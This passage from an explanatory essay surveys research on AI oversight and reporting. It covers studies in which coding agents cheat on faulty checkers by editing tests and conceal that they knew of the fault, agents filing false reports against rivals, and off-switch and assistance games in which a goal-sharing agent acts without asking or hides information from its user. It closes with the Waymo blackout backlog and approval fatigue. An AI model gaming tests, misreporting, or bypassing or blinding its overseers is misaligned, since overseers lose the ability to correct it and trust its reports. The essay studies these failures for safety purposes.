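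Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty automatic checkers, which rejected correct solutions or contained wrong data. An agent could solve the problem properly, report the fault or cheat, for example by editing the tests. Some agents got the reporting tool, some got a written policy against cheating, and some got both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
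|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| A brief warning in its instructions | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The agents solved as many problems as before, at about the same cost. The other two models, both Google Geminis, still cheated, and one of them cheated more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

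The agents often knew about the fault without reporting it. Across all runs, they expressed concern about the checker in their reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in the submitted answer only 12% of the time. Similarly, in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test with optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success in 43% of the 681 runs with cheating.

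Providing the tool wasn't enough to get agents to share this knowledge. They used it in 16% of runs without a policy and 26% of runs with one. In runs with the tool, adding reports to monitoring still raised the rate of identifying the real fault from 38% to 48%.

The study can't separate the effect of the reporting channel from the effect of the instructions, which told the agent that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Its evidence is also limited to nine problems from one source. An earlier study by Gomez supports the same conclusion in a very different setting, a simulated blackmail scenario where a reporting channel reduced the rate of harmful actions from 39% to 1%.

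### Does leniency invite misconduct?

If confession carries no penalty, an agent might cheat, confess and keep the proceeds. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) compares enforcement schemes with and without self-reporting, and the flange example shows why leniency need not weaken deterrence. When the vehicle is deciding whether to pull too hard, its expected loss from doing so is 2 if it stays silent and 1.9 if it reports, assuming the penalty for reporting is set at 1.9. The temptation to pull too hard is almost the same, but the crew now learns about the crack without having to search for it.

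If the penalty for reporting were zero, the vehicle would gain from any shortcut that benefited it. The penalty should therefore be just below p × F, but this is hard to set when the chance of discovery varies. Suppose half of all cracks have a 10% chance of discovery and half have 30%, and the vehicle learns which kind it has made only afterwards. With a reporting penalty of 1.9, it reports the cracks that are more likely to be discovered and stays silent about the others, for which the expected penalty is only 1. Its expected loss from careless work falls from 2 to 1.45. Feess and Walzl analyse this advantage of waiting in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*. In their simplest case, the more the chances vary, the less reporting should reduce the penalty. Aviation's ten-day deadline limits the advantage because it gives a pilot little time to find out whether anyone noticed.

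Confession training doesn't follow the economists' approach. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up by members of the OpenAI team, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), they add that the model also keeps the reward for its original bad behaviour. The objection is partly right, since nothing in the confession discourages the next violation. OpenAI accepts this, saying that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

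The method need not make cheating more attractive. A model that behaved well and truthfully reports it can earn the same reward for honesty as one that cheated and admits it. In the experiment with the weak grader, the model earned reward by cheating because the grader was easy to fool. Developers can use the confessions to find and repair such a grader. If they instead subtracted points from each answer the model confessed to faking, they would restore the penalty for confessing that the method was designed to remove.

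### Do cheap reports become noise?

The other objection is that agents will send too many reports if reporting has no downside for them, and that reviewers who read many false alarms may miss the real ones. In Gomez's study, 153 of the 154 reports named the actual fault, but agents had the tool only on faulty problems. The study ran sound problems without it, so it doesn't show how often agents would complain about a task with nothing wrong.

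False alarms matter because most real tasks are probably sound. Suppose 1% of tasks have a fault, and agents report 26% of the faulty tasks and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 tasks, the overseer receives 26 genuine reports and 198 false alarms.

Reports about other agents can also be dishonest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of AI agents that could report rule-breakers, and any report immediately removed the agent it named. Half of the agents had been trained on bad examples unrelated to the simulation, such as harmful medical advice. When agents competed for customers or attention, the badly trained ones filed false reports against rivals, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. When agents shared a fishery, the badly trained ones reported mostly accurately, apparently because removing agents that overfished protected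 their own catch.

A fixed penalty for reports that turn out to be false also discourages agents from reporting honest doubts, even if reporting is otherwise free. Suppose a correct warning is worth 10 points and the time spent reading any warning is worth 1. A warning is then worth sending if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the agent also loses 5 points for each false alarm, it will stay silent unless the chance is above 40%. The overseer misses the warnings with a chance between 10% and 40%, which may be well worth reading in dangerous work.

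Ye and Steinhardt's more robust design tracks each agent's reliability over time and makes penalties grow with repeated false reports, so an occasional honest mistake brings only a small penalty. Their best version removed half as many good agents as the simple rule did, while removing bad agents at the same rate. Any such score requires someone to establish which reports were false. Ye and Steinhardt used an AI judge to decide which agents had broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge 81% to 89% of the time.

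## Does more communication make an agent easier to stop?

Using the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, Garber and colleagues found that an extra report does not always make an agent easier to control, even when the agent and the human want exactly the same thing. This holds even if the report takes no resources to send and nobody punishes the agent for its contents. The result is surprising because more reports should inform the overseer and give the agent less reason to act alone.

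This game keeps the rules of the original off-switch game, where the agent can act, switch itself off or ask the human, except that each player now sees only part of the situation. An agent that acts without asking bypasses the off switch, so the share of cases in which it does so roughly measures how often the human has no chance to stop it.

### The File Deletion Game

A user wants an AI agent to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent's code is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Compatible code deletes the files, and runs faster on version 2.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, but modern code on version 1.0 crashes the computer. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is zero.

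| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, the code is worth +3 or −5, which averages −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth −1 or +5, which averages +2, so she agrees. Over the four equally likely cases, the pair earns an average of

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under this plan the user gives the wrong answer about legacy code every time. On version 1.0 she refuses it although it would have worked, and on version 2.0 she approves it although it will fail. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code:

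(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

This is the best the pair can do without messages. The agent bypasses the user in half of all cases, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goal.

Now let the agent report the code type when it asks. The user can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, so the pair earns

(3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.

In this case the agent asks every time. The pair earns more and the user can stop any run, so the supporters of frequent reporting are right on both counts.

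### A request is also a signal

When the agent asks only about modern code, the user can infer from a request that the code is modern, even if the agent adds no message. In the File Deletion Game, she would have given the same answers without this information. In another example from Garber and colleagues, the information in the request changes the human's answer.

The example works like a game with two coins. The agent sees one coin and the human sees the other. The action is worth +2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. If the agent always asks, the human learns nothing about the agent's coin. She expects a gain whichever side her own coin shows, so she always approves and the pair averages 0.5.

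The human and the agent can do better if the agent acts without asking when its coin shows heads and asks when it shows tails. A human who receives a request then knows that the agent's coin shows tails, so she approves only if her own shows heads. The average payoff rises to (−1 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.75. If the agent asked every time, she could not infer its coin from a request.

This helps explain why extra information can have odd effects on asking. Any joint plan amounts to a list of situations in which the action goes ahead. The two players can't treat two situations differently if neither player can tell them apart, so what they know limits which lists they can achieve. New information makes more lists possible. Because the old plans are still available, the best plan never gives the pair a lower payoff than before, but it may require more asking or less.

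### Knowing more can mean asking less

A variant of the File Deletion Game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B. Again, only the agent knows the code type.

| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only whether her version begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 1, both types of code lose on average, so she refuses. If it begins with 2, she approves. The agent does best by asking every time, and the pair earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

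Now suppose the user can see the full version number. The best plan is for her to refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1 and 2.0, while the agent asks about code B but runs code A without asking. The average rises to

(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

The agent stops asking about code A because the user's answers have changed. Before, asking about code A prevented the loss of 2 on version 1.1 but gave up the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The better-informed user can't tell code A from code B, so she approves both on version 1.1, where code B is worth +3. Asking about code A therefore no longer prevents the loss but still gives up the gain. If the agent kept asking about everything, the pair would earn 7/6.

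Giving an agent less information can also fail to make it rely more on the human. Garber and colleagues describe an agent that offers to fix a programmer's bugs. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the agent sees whether her code has few, some or many bugs. All six combinations are equally likely. As the number of bugs rises, the fix is worth +2, +3 or +4 for a novice and −4, −1 or +2 for an expert.

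An agent that can distinguish all three levels asks when there are few or some bugs. When there are many, it makes the fix without asking, because the fix then helps everyone. The pair earns 11/6. If the agent can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to ask only when there are few bugs and otherwise to make the fix without asking. The pair then earns 10/6, so giving the agent less precise information makes the outcome worse and the agent less likely to ask.

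### One more message

These changes gave one player information that neither had before. A report only passes on what the agent already knows, but reporting isn't always safer. Garber and colleagues show this by constructing games in which making one more message available turns an agent that always asks into one that almost never does.

In this example, the human is in one of four equally likely situations that only she can see. The agent sees one of three conditions, two with a probability of 1% each and one with a probability of 98%. To keep the numbers small, the table gives each payoff multiplied by the probability of its condition. The average payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

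| Human's situation | Rare condition 1 | Rare condition 2 | Common condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the pair does best if the agent asks every time. The human approves only in situation 4, and the pair earns 30/4 = 7.5. If the agent acted without asking in the common condition, the pair would earn slightly less, 7.375.

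If the agent has two messages to choose from, it can tell the human which rare condition it sees, and she can then approve the +5 as well as the +10 in each. In the common condition the agent acts without asking. Together, the agent and the human earn (15 + 15 + 9.5)/4 = 9.875, and the agent asks only 2% of the time. If it also asked in the common condition, it would have to use the same message for that condition and a rare one, so the human's answers would be less precise and they would earn 9.75.

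Adding a third message gives each condition its own message, so the human can give the right answer every time. The average rises to 10.375, and the agent goes back to always asking. A partial report can therefore make the agent ask less often, even though a complete report reverses that effect.

The table has +1.5 in one cell where Garber and colleagues' example has +1. With +1 and two messages, the plan that rarely asks only ties with one that always asks. With +1.5, it is strictly better. Requiring the agent to always ask would then lower the pair's average payoff by 0.125, just over 1%. The agent's behaviour can thus change a great deal for a very small gain.

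### A good outcome can come with less control

The two extreme cases are simpler. If the human knows everything the agent knows, or the agent can tell her everything it knows, the pair loses nothing when the agent always asks. If the agent knows everything the human knows, or the human can tell it everything she knows, the pair loses nothing when the agent never asks.

The File Deletion Game shows how these cases differ in their effect on control. Suppose the user tells the agent her version, but the agent doesn't tell her the code type. The agent then knows both and can run the code in the two good combinations. The pair again earns 2, but the user no longer has a say in whether the code runs.

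| Arrangement in the File Deletion Game | Average payoff | Cases in which the agent runs code unasked |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, agent always asks | 1 | 0% |
| No messages, agent asks only about modern code | 1.75 | 50% |
| Agent reports the code type and always asks | 2 | 0% |
| User reports her version and the agent decides | 2 | 50% |

An agent's deference to its overseer can work better when the agent sends the overseer reports, but it can become unnecessary if the overseer sends reports to the agent. The overseer still needs some channel to the agent, since a stop command is itself a message. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the command this way, with the human sending it along with her preferences and the robot able to block or cause its own shutdown.

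Counting requests can also overstate how much control the user has. An agent that knew the user's version could ask before each run without lowering the payoff. But it would ask only about code it already knew to be suitable. The user could stop any of these runs, but she can't judge the code, so she wouldn't know when to stop one and would approve every time.

In another of Garber and colleagues' games, the human becomes able to send the agent one of two messages. The agent then asks in 40% of cases, up from 20%, but it also acts without asking in 20% of cases, up from zero. Before the change, it switched itself off whenever it didn't ask.

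If the payoff includes everything the human wants, she has little reason to object to an agent that maximises it without asking her. Garber and colleagues point out that it may not. Suppose one legacy run in 50 also wipes an archive worth 100. The designers forgot to include this loss in the payoff, but the human would notice the problem if asked. The agent runs legacy code without asking in half of all cases, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 1/50 × 100 = 1. That is more than the 0.75 the pair gained by letting the agent skip those requests. The ability to stop an agent is valuable partly because designers make mistakes of this kind, and a model in which the payoff is always correct leaves out that value.

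### Agents that restrict what people see

An agent can also affect the information people get from other sources. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an agent that shares the human's goals would ever have a reason to restrict that information. In an *assistance game*, as in CIRL, only the human knows the goal that she and the agent share. An action counts as *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effects but given the human more information.

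Sometimes such an agent has a reason to reveal its own failures. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose her 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the agent turns the log on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average, so turning it on is the agent's best plan. Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere if the human also plays her best strategy.

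An agent that knows more than the user may have a reason to hide something. Suppose the user asks for a list of ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the agent knows which of the available versions work with her other software. If it can't send a message, its best plan is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

If the human knows the agent's rule for editing the list, the shorter list tells her more than the full one would. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the agent's whole plan, and the human knows that plan, there is always a best plan that doesn't interfere. The agent also has no need to edit the list if it can tell her everything it knows. But they warn that in practice messages take time and effort, and that people and agents may misunderstand each other.

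Reporting makes the agent easier to correct here, which matters because the agent could be wrong about compatibility. If it removes a version that would have worked, the user can't notice the mistake or choose that version. If it instead leaves the full list in place and tells her that four of the versions won't work, she gets the same advice but can overrule it.

The agent may also interfere to find out what the user likes. Suppose she has to choose between two ordinary computers, and the agent makes one look like a machine built for graphics chips. Her choice shows which kind she prefers, which helps the agent choose for her later. If she could tell the agent her preferences and it could tell her what it knows, it would not need to interfere.

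Human error gives an agent a third motive to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. A long manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. In the model of human choice that Emmons and colleagues use, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, she treats the difference as 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. The agent therefore has a slight reason to withhold the manual, even though neither side has private information.

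Garber and colleagues found something similar with a human who doesn't consider what a request implies. In one example, showing her less raises the average payoff from 1/3 to 1/2. An agent that controls what information the overseer gets may therefore have a reason to limit it, even with no aims of its own.

### When the overseer ignores the warning

A report can also fail because the overseer doesn't take it as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game in which both sides have private information and asking carries a penalty. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the operator on the floor can't see.

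The move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsafe, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

If she treats a request as routine, she will approve the move. She would refuse only if she put the chance that the shelf is unsafe above about 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the load falls.

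Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, so the operator learns of the danger from the request. The robot doesn't know how much she values safety compared with speed, and Tong assumes it puts the chance that she would want to stop the move at 50%. On average, the arrangement gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Asking about an unsafe shelf is worthwhile if the chance that she would stop the move is above about 12%, however safe she thought the shelf was beforehand.

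If a rule required the robot to ask before every move, the operator could no longer use its requests to tell safe shelves from unsafe ones. A message that the bracket has collapsed would warn the operator under either rule, provided the operator believed it. People who want an agent to seek approval for many actions therefore have good reason to require an explanation with each request.

Over repeated moves, the operator may learn from accidents that the robot's proposals can be dangerous. The robot can also teach her what a request means by asking whenever the shelf is unsafe. In Tong's version, she responds one round late, so the first request does not prevent that round's accident. The analysis compares this policy only with never asking, and does not show whether it is better than letting her learn from accidents.

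### How far the results apply

All these results are about what can happen in theory. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples would often arise in practice, and some depend on the exact numbers. In the game with three versions, for example, changing the payoff for code A on version 1.0 from +1 to −1 makes the better-informed user's agent keep asking about everything.

The games also assume that the players find the best joint plan, which can be very hard to compute. However, most of the unexpected changes in asking don't require the human to treat requests as signals. The examples with three versions and with the bug-fixing agent work the same way if she decides only from what she can see herself.

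Shared goals matter most for the reassuring result about complete reports. If the agent wanted to run code whether or not it was suitable, the user couldn't rely on its description of the code type. An independent scan could give her the same information, and she could still get the average payoff of 2 if the agent had to wait for her answer. Monitoring can replace the report when the overseer doesn't trust the agent, but the agent must still be required to wait.

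Garber and colleagues also assume in their games that human feedback carries no penalty. If each request in the File Deletion Game reduced the payoff by more than 0.5, the human and agent would do better if the agent ran legacy code without asking, even though it could report the code type. The game also lasts only one step, whereas an agent on a long job might have further reasons to avoid being switched off.

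Even the original off-switch game's result may be too optimistic. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer to a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The agent may not value learning, or it may value learning but not be certain to learn what people want.

### Putting deference first

These problems arise because the agent asks only when asking improves the payoff. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes giving deference a separate value that outweighs the task. The agent's first priority is to wait for the human. After that it must keep the off switch working, tell the truth and avoid effects that are hard to reverse. The task comes last, with so little weight that succeeding at it can never make up for failing to wait.

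An agent that must wait in every case does so whatever it or the user knows, so giving the user more information can't make it wait less. In the File Deletion Game without messages, this requirement would lower the pair's payoff from 1.75 to 1. If the agent could report the code type, they would earn 2 and lose nothing by waiting. Under this requirement, a truthful report can help a rational user decide without reducing her control.

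But waiting doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can be correctable without being beneficial, or the reverse. An obedient agent can do harm if the human approves the wrong actions, and a helpful one can ignore the off switch. The proof that this design does no harm on average needs further assumptions, including that the human switches the agent off whenever her information suggests this would be better.

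Developers would also have to train an agent that really has these priorities. Nayebi derives a limit on how often an imperfectly trained agent would break them, but the single-step version assumes that the agent's learned values are close to the intended ones in every situation. That would be very hard to confirm for a large language model. An approval requirement enforced by other software depends less on training. If the operating system blocks any code the user hasn't approved, and the agent can't change that setting, the agent has to wait for approval whatever its values are. The user still needs an honest report or an independent scan to know which code to approve.

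## Can overseers keep up with the reports?

Software that blocks an agent's next action until someone approves it cannot ensure that anyone answers. On the evening of 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stood in San Francisco intersections waiting for staff to confirm a decision that the company had designed the cars to make themselves. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

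### The San Francisco power cut

When a Waymo car's self-driving software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance worker, who replies without taking over the steering. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends back advice about the safest action, and the car typically then carries on.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. But a car may still ask for confirmation first, as Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

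A fire at an electrical substation caused the power cut, which affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed two weeks later, is the response of the city's transport agency, which also wrote on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers. The following sequence comes from both filings.

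| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved. |
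| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo blocking a street near a fire. |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A city transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes by another stopped car. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. It believes this is an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

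Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Some accounts confuse the two figures. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, for example, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 in the area. Waymo also pointed out that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since ordinary congestion can hold a car up for two minutes, so the 1,593 stops can't be treated as a count of unanswered questions from the cars.

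More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks and two by first responders, but the city has records of first responders moving at least four cars.

City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city needed the hotline to get cars moved out of the way, but the emergency that stopped the cars also overloaded the hotline. Eventually the mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), Lurie's messages suggest that he didn't immediately learn that the service had stopped.

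### Too few staff or a broken network?

Waymo says the scale of the power cut caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers. Fortune quotes a more critical account from Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles. He saw no sign that the cars' software had failed and called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

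These accounts agree on the mechanism but not on whether Waymo should have been ready for it. The evidence mostly supports Koopman. The first signals had been dark for five hours before the requests surged, and power cuts are common in California. Waymo also had an earlier warning about its hotline. SFMTA says that during another emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response.

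An earlier suspension might have helped less than it seems, though. Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 pm, so suspending service at the first signs would have gained less than an hour. Cars already on the road would still have had to cross dark traffic signals to return, and the city's reports peaked after the suspension.

The mobile network's role is less clear. In the first days, several experts told reporters they suspected the cars had lost their connection. A Waymo spokesperson seemed to agree, saying in an email quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that the power cut's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed. But in its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests.

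A backlog was probably the main cause, with patchy coverage making it worse by an unknown amount. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, which fits slow answers better than a network outage, although coverage could have been intermittent. Extra staff can shorten a queue but can't reach a car that has no signal, so the remedy depends on the cause.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested poor management of the queue as another possible cause. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymos. If staff answer the oldest question first, they may clear a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer, so the cleared car still can't move. Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, but he was speculating that Waymo might have the same problem.

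### How a backlog forms

Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the time an answer takes, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a thousand cars each send one request every 20 hours, or 50 an hour in total. Five staff who each take a minute per answer can handle 300 an hour, so they are busy a sixth of the time and a car hardly ever has to wait.

Then the power fails, and every car asks once an hour. The staff now receive 1,000 requests an hour. Each takes one minute to answer, and the staff can still answer only 300 an hour, so the backlog grows by 700 an hour. The growth slows because waiting cars don't reach the next dark signal. It stops when about 700 cars are waiting and 300 are moving, since 300 moving cars send as many requests as the staff can answer. A car joining the queue at that point waits 2 hours and 20 minutes for an answer.

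A manager who looked only at averages would barely notice an hour like this. One such hour in a 30-day month raises the monthly average from 50 requests an hour to 51.

Ordinary random variation wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the cars request help independently of one another, the hourly total nearly always stays between about 30 and 70. With a larger fleet and a proportionally larger staff, the total varies even less relative to its size, which is why a small shared team can serve a great many cars. But this works only if the cars need help at different times. A power cut or an earthquake affects them all at once, so their requests arrive together, and in such an emergency a late answer can hold up an ambulance.

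### Four ways to keep up

In the invented example, the company could keep up by having 17 staff on duty instead of five, or by answering each request in 18 seconds instead of 60. It could also run no more than 300 cars, or have each car send a request less often than once every 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Extra staff are the obvious choice, but they are expensive if 12 more people have to be on duty all month to cover one hour. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives its actual staffing as about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo told San Francisco's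 supervisors in March 2026 that it can add remote staff as demand rises, but it didn't say how many people it had added for surges.

Faster answers cost less but are probably less careful. Bad advice would matter less if the car reliably rejected it. Senator Markey's office surveyed seven companies in 2026 and reported that all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. It also reported that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo cast doubt on this claim.

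Koopman's remedy was to take cars off the road. This works best if the company acts before requests for help start to queue, while the cars can still return to base without sending many.

Waymo mainly responded by having its cars ask fewer questions. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, and cars with this information need to ask about fewer dark signals. This uses the same correlation that caused the trouble, because if a thousand cars ask the same question for the same reason, one answer may do for all of them, much as one answer in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's analysis could settle every pipe of one kind. Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals, so that staff can respond before the backlog is large.

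If a shared answer is wrong, it affects every car in the region. Police officers directed traffic at some intersections that evening, and a car that treated those as four-way stops would have been wrong to take its turn. The cars still have to recognise such exceptions one at a time. The marking also helps only with power cuts, and the next emergency may raise a question that nobody has answered in advance.

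### What regulators did in 2026

As of early October 2026, no regulator appears to have published a formal finding on the cause of the stoppages. But state agencies wrote new rules, some of which cover the problems the power cut exposed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the main set of rules in April. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. Companies must also report when their cars become immobilised, and remote staff must meet training and qualification standards. The announcement doesn't mention the power cut, and part of the package carries out a 2024 state law, so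 the rules aren't simply a response to that evening. The announcement also doesn't mention a minimum number of remote staff per car, which would affect a backlog most directly.

SFMTA had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to go further and require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that commissioners could vote on from 8 October, deals with other matters, such as permits, airports and vehicles built without a driver's seat.

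Waymo's cars were caught in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie argued that California's rules still don't adequately cover major incidents, whether planned or unplanned. He also cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). It is unclear whether overloaded remote staff contributed this time, but the episode suggests that a remedy for dark traffic signals would not cover other mass events.

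### When the queue disappears but nobody is reading

Waymo's overload was visible because the cars stopped. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions on a computer can hide the same overload by clicking "yes" faster. This clears the queue and keeps the work going, but the approvals no longer involve any judgement. People often call this *approval fatigue*.

Engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the operators of automated factories and power plants. She observed that designers automate a job because they think a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand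 also lose the skills they need to take over.

A traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write down the instrument readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a rule can require someone to press an approval button, and a log can record that they did, but neither shows whether they understood the request.

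*Automation bias* is the related tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight in which students had to respond to events on a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and was usually right. These students responded to only 59% of the events the aid failed to mention, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups could see the gauges, so the difference came from relying on the aid. Trained professionals might do better than students, but the result suggests that overseers who are used to being told about problems may stop looking for unreported ones.

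Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 93% of them if 93% were harmless and sensible.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

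Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may simply reflect that people who approve every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The experienced users also chose to keep using the product, and they may have differed from the others from the start. Most importantly, the figures cover only interventions, not the harmful actions that people failed to notice.

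An employer could measure reviewers' attention directly by mixing a few requests that should be refused in with the real ones. The share of these that a reviewer catches is a much better measure of attention than the share of requests approved. Airports do something similar when they add images of fictitious weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine.

Asking for fewer approvals can produce better oversight, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request catches 90% of the harmful ones but needs 6 hours and 40 minutes. If she spends ten seconds on each, she finishes in 33 minutes but catches only 30%. If the agent instead sends her only 20 requests, including the two harmful ones, she can spend two minutes on each, finish in 40 minutes and catch 90% again. This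 benefit depends on the harmful requests being among the 20 selected, and reporting by exception is limited by the same selection problem.

### Can software do the reviewing?

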